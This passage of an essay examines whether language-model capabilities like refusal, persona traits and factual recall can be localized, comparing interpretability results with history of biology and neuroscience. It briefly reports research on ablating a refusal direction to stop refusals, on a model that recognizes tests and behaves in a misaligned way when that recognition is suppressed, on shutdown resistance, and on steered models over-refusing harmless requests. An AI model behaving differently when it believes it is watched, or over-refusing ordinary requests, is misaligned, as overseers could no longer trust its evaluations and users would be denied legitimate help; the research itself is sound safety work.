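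Researchers then began reporting direct localizations again. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how chat models decline harmful requests, as they usually do. In each of 13 open models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they traced refusal to one direction in the residual stream. When they removed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When they added it, the models refused harmless requests too, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

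Arditi and colleagues called the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal, which slightly overstated how necessary it was. In one of their tests, they removed the direction from Llama-2 70B but included the model's default instructions in the prompt. The model gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of requests, so something else was probably also preventing them.

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) extended the approach to character traits in two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and a tendency to make up facts, and also tested four other traits, including humor and optimism. Adding a trait's direction made the model display the trait. Subtracting it after training reduced the trait but also made the model less capable, so the direction affected more than the trait itself.

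It isn't clear what these experiments localize. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) proposes that a persona vector is a gateway, a single direction that gives access to many circuits the model already has. If so, the sycophancy direction selects a way of behaving, and other parts of the model produce the flattery. The directions may not be very specific either. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that directions extracted from a model playing various roles reduced sycophancy about as well as a direction made for that purpose. Bechtel and Richardson's warning about stimulation experiments applies here too.

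Refusal soon turned out to be more complicated. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, compared 11 sets of requests, including hate speech, questions with missing information and requests for things a model can't do. Each set gave a different direction. The cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

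Yet adding any of the 11 directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or by asking for the missing details. The effects may be similar partly because the directions overlap. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding ten units of one also adds five units along the other. Overlap wouldn't explain why the few pairs that were nearly at right angles also had similar effects.

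Removing a direction was more informative than adding one. Without the direction for unsafe requests, the model refused almost none of those requests but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety, so a single direction can't be the whole mechanism. Using feature dictionaries, Joad and colleagues found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a subject or style. They don't claim that their interventions establish the causal mechanism.

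*Minionese* (2026) describes two other corrections, both from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and showed that some prompts get a model to comply even though it still represents the request as harmful. Their account is a complex localization because it divides refusal into at least two operations, recognizing harm and declining.

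### The order of the dates

Putting these results beside the cases from earlier sections gives the following order:

| Year | Proposal | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | NETtalk's hidden units mostly represent several regularities each | No localization to single units |
| 2017 | One unit for sentiment | Direct |
| 2020 | Circuits for dogs' heads and cars | Complex |
| 2021 | A few neurons for each fact | Direct |
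| 2022 | 26 heads for indirect object identification | Complex |
| 2024 | One direction for refusal | Direct |
| 2025 | Attribution graph for the capital of Texas | Complex |
| 2025 | One direction for each character trait | Direct |
| 2026 | Shared and specialized features for refusal | Complex |

The table lists only some of the best-known proposals, so it can't show how common each kind was in a given year. Complex localizations may well have become more common, but someone would have to classify a large sample of papers to find out. The table does rule out a strict sequence for the field as a whole, because interpretability researchers have gone back to direct localization several times. Biochemists didn't return to zymase once they had a chain of reactions.

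Researchers already knew about distributed representation when they started with single units. Connectionists had studied it thirty years before the sentiment neuron. *Zoom In* describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It also reports that InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, then spreads the car signal in the next layer over neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It is one of the main obstacles to complex localization, and they described it in the same essay as one of the first complex localizations.

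Interpretability research has mostly not reached the last stage of the sequence. Researchers have found signs of integration, such as the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but no one has yet used integration to explain a transformer's capacity the way the recycling of ATP and NAD explains fermentation. When researchers mention that parts compensate for one another, it is usually to explain why their experiments are hard to interpret.

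### The pragmatic turn

Some researchers changed their aims because of these difficulties. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind said they had given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of future AI and judge their progress by "proxy tasks", measurable tests on current models.

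They were disappointed with the results of the more ambitious research, including their own. Much of their work in 2024 was on sparse autoencoders. They had expected classifiers built from an autoencoder's features to generalize better to unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false. They still recommend the method for discovering things in a model that nobody thought to look for.

Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognizing that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The pragmatic approach can therefore favor single directions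 as tools for changing behavior, without implying that they explain it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) went further some months earlier in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of effort had failed to provide insight into AI behavior, and blamed a "flawed foundational assumption". Shortly before, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the assumption is the cause, more time and better tools won't help.

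They cited a decision at Google DeepMind as evidence. In the newsletter version of their article, they describe it as giving less priority to mechanistic interpretability, but on the AI Frontiers website they say it gave less priority to sparse autoencoders. The second description is closer to the team's own account, and it makes the decision much weaker evidence, because research in a field can continue after researchers abandon one of its methods.

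The claim that the field has provided no insight also seems too strong. Wang et al. and Merullo et al. each described a circuit that led to correct predictions. But these successes concern small models and narrow tasks, so they don't answer the worry that the approach won't scale. Nanda's team shares that worry and says that near-complete reverse engineering still feels far out of reach. They can't rule out that it would work with more time and investment, and they regard it as one bet among several.

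Others think the pragmatists concede too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and practical results side by side, because the practical measure will crowd out understanding. Nanda's team had anticipated a similar objection and pointed out that a proxy task can test understanding. In one such task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to discover it.

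Another of the team's examples supports the critics more than the team intended. The team notes that the single-direction account of refusal can be tested, because it predicts that removing the direction will stop a model from refusing. This mostly held for harmful requests, but Joad and colleagues tested other kinds of refusal and found that the account was incomplete. An account can therefore pass a practical test while leaving something out, and the gap may not be found unless someone looks for cases where the account should fail.

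### Whether this is settling for description

The pragmatic turn somewhat resembles the retreat to description that Bechtel and Richardson criticized in Flourens. Knowing that a model flatters people more when we add a certain direction to its activations doesn't explain how it produces the flattery, just as Flourens's rule about lost brain tissue didn't explain memory.

The comparison is unfair to the pragmatists in other ways. Flourens claimed that the cerebrum works as a whole, while Nanda's team makes no such claim about neural networks. The team chose its approach because it wants results within about ten years, and it particularly values work that produces them within two to five, in case very capable AI arrives that soon. It also still investigates what causes particular behaviors, such as models resisting being shut down. And unlike Flourens's rule, the Sonnet 4.5 result immediately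 raises a further question, how a model recognizes a test.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are closer to the historical critics of mechanism, since they fault the assumption that a model divides into mechanisms, not the time the research is taking. This resemblance doesn't make them wrong. Gall's critics were right to reject the faculties he proposed, and the later success of localization in the brain is weak evidence about whether a language model divides up in the same way.

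In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a program they call learning mechanics, which seeks laws for coarse statistics of a whole network, such as how its performance improves with scale. They want to derive these laws from first principles, so the program is less descriptive than it first appears. They also expect the theory to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, as physics does with biology, so studying the whole network does not mean giving up on understanding its parts.

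### One phenomenon or one researcher

The sequence fits research on some individual phenomena better than the field as a whole. Researchers described refusal in terms of one direction in 2024, separate directions for harm and refusal in 2025, and a shared core with specialized additions in 2026. Explanations of factual recall also moved from a storage location to several operations. Both lines of research have so far stopped at complex localization.

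We should expect some of this whatever the network is like, because once somebody has published the simplest possible account, later researchers can improve on it only by complicating it. The refusal case is more interesting because researchers corrected the account partly in response to a specific failure. Some refusals remained after they had removed the supposed mechanism.

Research on other phenomena hasn't followed this sequence. Work on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small started with a complex localization. Work on induction heads went in nearly the reverse order. Olsson and colleagues started from a pair of cooperating heads and then suggested a direct localization of in-context learning.

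There is even less evidence that individual researchers go through the sequence. Robert Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, reported that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". This is a change in how much Nanda expects anyone to understand, not a move from simple to complex localization. In 2024 he coauthored both Chughtai and colleagues' complex localization of factual recall and Arditi and colleagues' simple localization of refusal. Coauthored papers are an imperfect record of what one person believes, but these two suggest that he was willing to use either kind of explanation, depending on the phenomenon.

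## Whether a failed decomposition shows a fact about the network or a limit of the method

Calling a neural network an integrated system can mean that its organization largely determines what its parts do, so no method will let anyone understand the parts well one at a time. It can also mean only that nobody has managed to divide the network yet. The same evidence often fits both meanings. For example, Nanda and colleagues spent at least six person-months on the layers that look up an athlete's sport and found no recognizable steps inside them. There may be no such steps, or finding them may require other tools.

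If a dangerous capability has no separable parts, a developer should stop looking for a component to delete. But if the decomposition failed because of limits in the methods, better methods might find one.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) attributes failed decompositions to the networks themselves. It argues that dense connections produce interactions too complicated to separate, and that because of superposition, attempts to localize a concept in a specific part of a network "will typically fail". But in the earlier example with recipes, DNA sequences and legal citations, superposition only prevented localization to single neurons, and each topic still had its own direction. Whether an attempt fails therefore depends partly on whether the researcher looks for concepts only in single neurons or also in directions.

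### Whether repeated failure counts against localization

Brain researchers had this argument two decades earlier. In *The New Phrenology* (2001), William Uttal predicted that nobody would divide mental operations into elementary ones located in distinct brain regions. Bechtel (2002), in *Decomposing the brain*, replied that early decompositions are likely to be too simple and wrong, and that researchers make progress by revising them. Uttal (2002), in *Response to Bechtel and Lloyd*, noted that both sides considered the existence of cognitive modules an open question. He thought Bechtel's optimism rested on the history of other sciences and should be tempered by the limits of the approach.

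Bechtel's reply is good advice about what to try next, but it isn't evidence that the parts exist. Someone who treats every failure as a step towards a better decomposition could never discover that there isn't one. Fermentation research suggests that a failure is useful when it helps researchers see what to change. When Harden and Young found that a single enzyme couldn't explain their results, they used the amounts of gas and phosphate to work out what was missing. The failures of the single-direction account of refusal were useful in the same way, because they showed which refusals it didn't cover. Uttal's pessimism is more reasonable when failures give researchers no such help.

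Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in *Constraints on Localization and Decomposition as Explanatory Strategies in the Biological Sciences* (2013) that systems neuroscience already has explanations that violate both localization and decomposition. In their view, philosophers must either broaden the concept of a mechanism to include these explanations or admit that some biological explanations aren't mechanistic. In a follow-up paper, they added that these violations are not an artifact of studying the systems as networks.

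But an explanation can succeed without referring to parts even when the system has them. An engineer can explain why a message crosses a small-world network quickly by citing its few long connections, without knowing what any node does. The nodes may still have clear functions, so the success of such explanations doesn't show that decomposition would fail.

In *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, Zednik objects to how Bechtel and Richardson drew the limits of mechanistic explanation. They relied on Simon's classification of systems by how strongly their parts interact. But what researchers can discover and describe also depends on their methods, which improve over time.

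Zednik's counterexample is a simulated agent that Randall Beer studied in 2003. The agent has 14 neurons and moves sideways beneath a falling object. It was evolved by an algorithm to catch circles and avoid diamonds, which it does by moving back and forth under the object before settling in one place. Sixteen equations describe the system completely, but it's hard to see from them why the agent behaves this way. Beer therefore treated the agent as one part and its environment as another. For each view of the object, he calculated the speed the agent would settle into if the view stayed fixed. Then he traced how the agent's movement changed the view. Together, the two descriptions explain the back-and-forth movement and predict which changes to the agent will make it misjudge a shape.

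The agent and its environment affect each other constantly, so Simon would not have called them nearly decomposable, yet Beer could describe each one separately. This supports Zednik's claim that strong interaction alone doesn't rule out a mechanistic explanation of a system. Beer's example is less helpful for explaining the inside of a network, because he treated the agent's whole brain as a single part. An interpretability researcher who did the same would treat a language model as one part and the text it reads as the other.

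Researchers' expectations also influence the kind of explanation they look for. In *Motivations for the Kohler strategy*, Anderson says that explaining the brain by its components is appropriate for someone who expects it to be nearly decomposable. He expects a massive network with many overlapping hierarchies, so he prefers a more flexible framework. This is a reasonable way to choose a research program, but the choice isn't evidence that the expectation is correct.

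Researchers may not have to choose one kind of explanation. Daniel Burnston discusses Bechtel's "integrative" pluralism in an article on the scope and limits of mechanistic explanation, according to a research institute's announcement (KLI, *Biological Theory's June issue is out*, 2026). On this view, distinct models contribute different resources to explaining the same system, so a circuit diagram and a law about the whole network could both be useful. Whether a developer can cleanly remove a particular capability would still depend on the network.

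### Methods that fail on a system with known parts

One way to find out what a failed decomposition shows is to try the methods on a system that certainly has parts. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this with the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They studied a simulation of its 3,510 transistors as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic for the rest of the processor.

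Jonas and Kording first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still started:

| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 | 45% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |

The chip's transistors implement simple functions such as addition, not particular games. But some were necessary for only one game, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. A transistor that carries a digit in large sums, for instance, could be essential to one game and irrelevant to another that never adds large numbers while starting up.

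The other methods did little better. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but the five that Jonas and Kording examined were not directly related to it. A method for detecting influence between regions correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method summarized the activity of all the transistors in six patterns. Some matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but the patterns revealed little about how the chip computes.

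Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram of the chip and could record or remove anything, so missing data doesn't explain the failures. Their results show that these methods can fail even on a system with a clear division of labor. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked would have mistaken most of the failures for successes and come away with a list of parts and wrong functions for many of them, which Bechtel and Richardson would call false localization.

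Jonas and Kording's study is a warning about single ablations and correlations, but it doesn't show that activation patching would fail on the same chip. Interpretability researchers can copy activations between runs, and Jonas and Kording tried nothing comparable. Jonas and Kording also say that lesions would have told them more if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this because they can write any prompt they like.

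### Many explanations of one small network

A method can also find parts too easily. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made it small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer by themselves, and an average of about 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In total, they found 45,543 pairs of a circuit and an interpretation, most of them incompatible with one another.

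In a smaller invented network, two interpretations can both fit. Neuron 1 counts the inputs that are on, neuron 2 counts the inputs that are off, and the output is the smaller of the two counts.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One on | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both on | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who treats any value above 0 as "yes" will say that neuron 1 detects whether at least one input is on, neuron 2 detects whether at least one is off, and the output is on when both answers are yes. One who treats only 2 as "yes" will say that neuron 1 detects whether both inputs are on, neuron 2 detects whether both are off, and the output is on when both answers are no. Both accounts predict every output correctly, but they assign different operations to the same neurons.

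Activation patching can distinguish the two accounts. Suppose we turn both inputs on but set neuron 1 to 1, the value copied from a run with one input on. The smaller count is still 0, so the output stays off, as the first account predicts. Both answers in the second account are now no, so it wrongly predicts that the output will turn on.

Méloux and colleagues also tested interpretations with interventions of this kind. They tried only two algorithms for XOR, yet found 159 ways to place them in the network that passed the tests perfectly, including some for each algorithm. Patching can therefore rule out some accounts and still leave more than one.

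These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two accounts count as different even if they describe the same algorithm and differ only slightly in its location. But the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Learning many tasks may also reduce the number for language models, though they are vastly larger.

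Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either. They also consider the pragmatic answer that several explanations are acceptable if each one lets researchers predict and control the network's behavior. This seems right for many engineering purposes, but it is less satisfactory for deciding which of Bechtel and Richardson's categories a network belongs to, because an easy decomposition may result more from the test than from the network.

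It might help to look for what the candidate accounts share, because a claim that holds under every surviving account is safer than any one of them. Zednik describes a study in which Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery evolved 77 different neural circuits that could steer a simulated worm towards a chemical. The connections differed, but all 77 circuits changed the worm's direction in the same basic way when the chemical became stronger or weaker. These were separate networks, not rival accounts of one network, but the same approach could work for rival accounts.

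### Dividing the weights

Some researchers have looked for better parts into which to divide a network. The Goodfire-led paper *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) divides a model's weights into components, rather than its activations into features. These components can cut across neurons and attention heads.

In the lemon and lime network, for example, ablating a single weight damaged both memories, but subtracting lemon's share from all four weights removed only the memory of lemon. A method that looks for pieces of the weights that are often unnecessary would therefore separate the two memories.

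Braun and colleagues' method searches for such pieces in a language model. The pieces must add up to the original weights, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. It must also be possible to remove the unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, in any combination. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would wrongly count both as unimportant, but removing just one changes the score. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the method tries random ones and also searches for those that do the most damage.

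Braun and colleagues applied the method to an ordinary dense transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method found about 10,000 components in use, of which an average of 205, or 2.1%, were needed at each token. Giving it up to four times as many components didn't increase the number it used, whereas feature dictionaries tend to split features as they grow.

Most components in the attention layers spread over several heads. In the second layer, one pair of components produces attention to the previous token in several heads at once, including one that gives that token about 60% of its attention and would naturally be called a previous-token head. When Braun and colleagues removed one member of the pair, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time might have concluded that they were redundant or depended on one another, although the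 behavior is simpler to describe in terms of the components.

The method also shows how a small circuit can mislead. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 0.586. Braun and colleagues found six components that raise this to 0.895 when they run without the others. The six form two paths, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other making a pronoun more likely after "lost". But with the six kept fully on, a search over how strongly to include the other components found a mixture that lowered the probability below 0.0005. The six promote "her" but don't suppress the paths to other answers.

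When Braun and colleagues required a circuit to withstand such a search, it grew to 150 components. Its worst-case probability was 0.443, so even this circuit is incomplete, and the researchers don't claim to understand all of it. A similar circuit for "The prince lost his crown" had 160 components and shared 95 of them with the first. This suggests that the model uses many of the same components for both sentences, but that a full account of even one pronoun would be long.

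The decomposition of the whole model is imperfect too. When Braun and colleagues randomly removed components that the method had marked as unimportant, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they searched longer for damaging combinations of components to remove, its predictions broke down completely. They argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, so it isn't clear how much of this counts against the method. For now, the results are fairly good evidence that a small dense model divides better into weight components than into attention heads, but they don't show whether the remaining errors come from the method or from real dependence between parts of the model.

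### Training networks that are easier to divide

Other researchers change the network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained transformers in which most weights are zero, so each component connects to only a few others. They then removed as much of each network as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models. Removing only the circuit severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

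According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), weight-sparse transformers keep only "some language modeling capability". The lower capability doesn't explain their smaller circuits, because Gao and colleagues compared sparse and dense models with similar prediction errors.

This shows that a transformer can do these tasks with a small, separable circuit, so the tasks themselves don't require entanglement. Because Gao and colleagues used the same method on sparse and dense models, a general weakness of the method can't alone explain the difference. Dense models really are harder to divide into small sets of the parts used in the study. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* makes a similar comparison for single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had an interpretation, which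 was not true of dense models.

This partly supports Seet and colleagues' claim that dense connections are an obstacle. It doesn't show that dense models are integrated, because they may divide into parts of another kind, such as components of the weights. Training can also make a network more local without the special hardware that Seet and colleagues propose.

A circuit in a sparse model does not necessarily explain a dense one. To connect them, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. The combined system still predicts text well with some layers from each model. Researchers could use the bridges to check whether a change with a known effect in the sparse model has the same effect in the dense one. Even then, the two models might produce matching activations through different computations.

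### What would justify calling a network integrated

How much a failed decomposition should change anyone's mind depends on how often the method would fail if the parts existed. Suppose that a researcher starts out thinking it equally likely that a network is integrated or divisible, and that no method can divide an integrated one. If a method misses a fraction m of divisible networks, then after it fails

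probability of integration = 1 / (1 + m).

Here are four cases with invented figures:

| What failed | m | Probability of integration |
|---|---|---|
| A method that misses 80% of divisible networks | 0.8 | 56% |
| A method that misses 10% of them | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two methods that each miss half, independently | 0.25 | 80% |
| Two methods that always miss the same half | 0.5 | 67% |

The first two rows show why researchers need to test their methods on networks whose parts they already know. A failed decomposition is strong evidence that a network lacks separable parts only if the method usually finds such parts where they exist. Handmade networks and sparse transformers could serve as known cases, although a method that works on them could still miss the parts of a dense model. Researchers should also try the method on networks built to have no such parts. If it reports parts there too, then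 its finding parts in other networks is only weak evidence that they exist.

The last two rows show why the methods should be independent. Ablating attention heads and patching them will both go wrong if heads are the wrong parts to study. A second failure is more informative if the second method makes different assumptions, for instance by dividing the weights instead. Methods can also give different results for the same part. Hu and colleagues cite research on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing immediately, while permanently damaging it caused only a temporary deficit. A researcher with only one of these results could easily misjudge what the region contributes.

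Even if many independent attempts to decompose a network fail, there may be a right division that nobody has thought of. A convincing case for integration therefore also needs positive evidence that the whole determines the parts' roles. Hu and colleagues describe a good example of testing how parts depend on one another. In a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements, neurons in both hemispheres stay active while the animal waits to respond. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was disturbed but soon recovered. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait was over. The researchers concluded that each hemisphere could keep the preparation going and could restore the other.

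In a transformer, such evidence would be finding a component whose role kept changing with the activity of other components in ways that no short description predicted. The conclusion would apply only to the division into parts that was tested. Getting the same result under other divisions would strengthen it, though nobody can test them all.

A theoretical reason to expect decomposition to fail would also help, but it would have to show that the network's lookup has no parts. Nanda and colleagues suggested that memorized facts have too little structure to produce reusable intermediate steps. A lack of structure does limit how short a description of the whole lookup can be. If names gave no clue about an athlete's sport and the three sports were equally common, any exact record of 1,500 athletes' sports would need about 2,400 bits, whatever method a researcher used. But the lack of structure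 doesn't show that the lookup has no parts, because a computer database can store equally arbitrary facts and still divide the work into finding an address and reading what is stored there.
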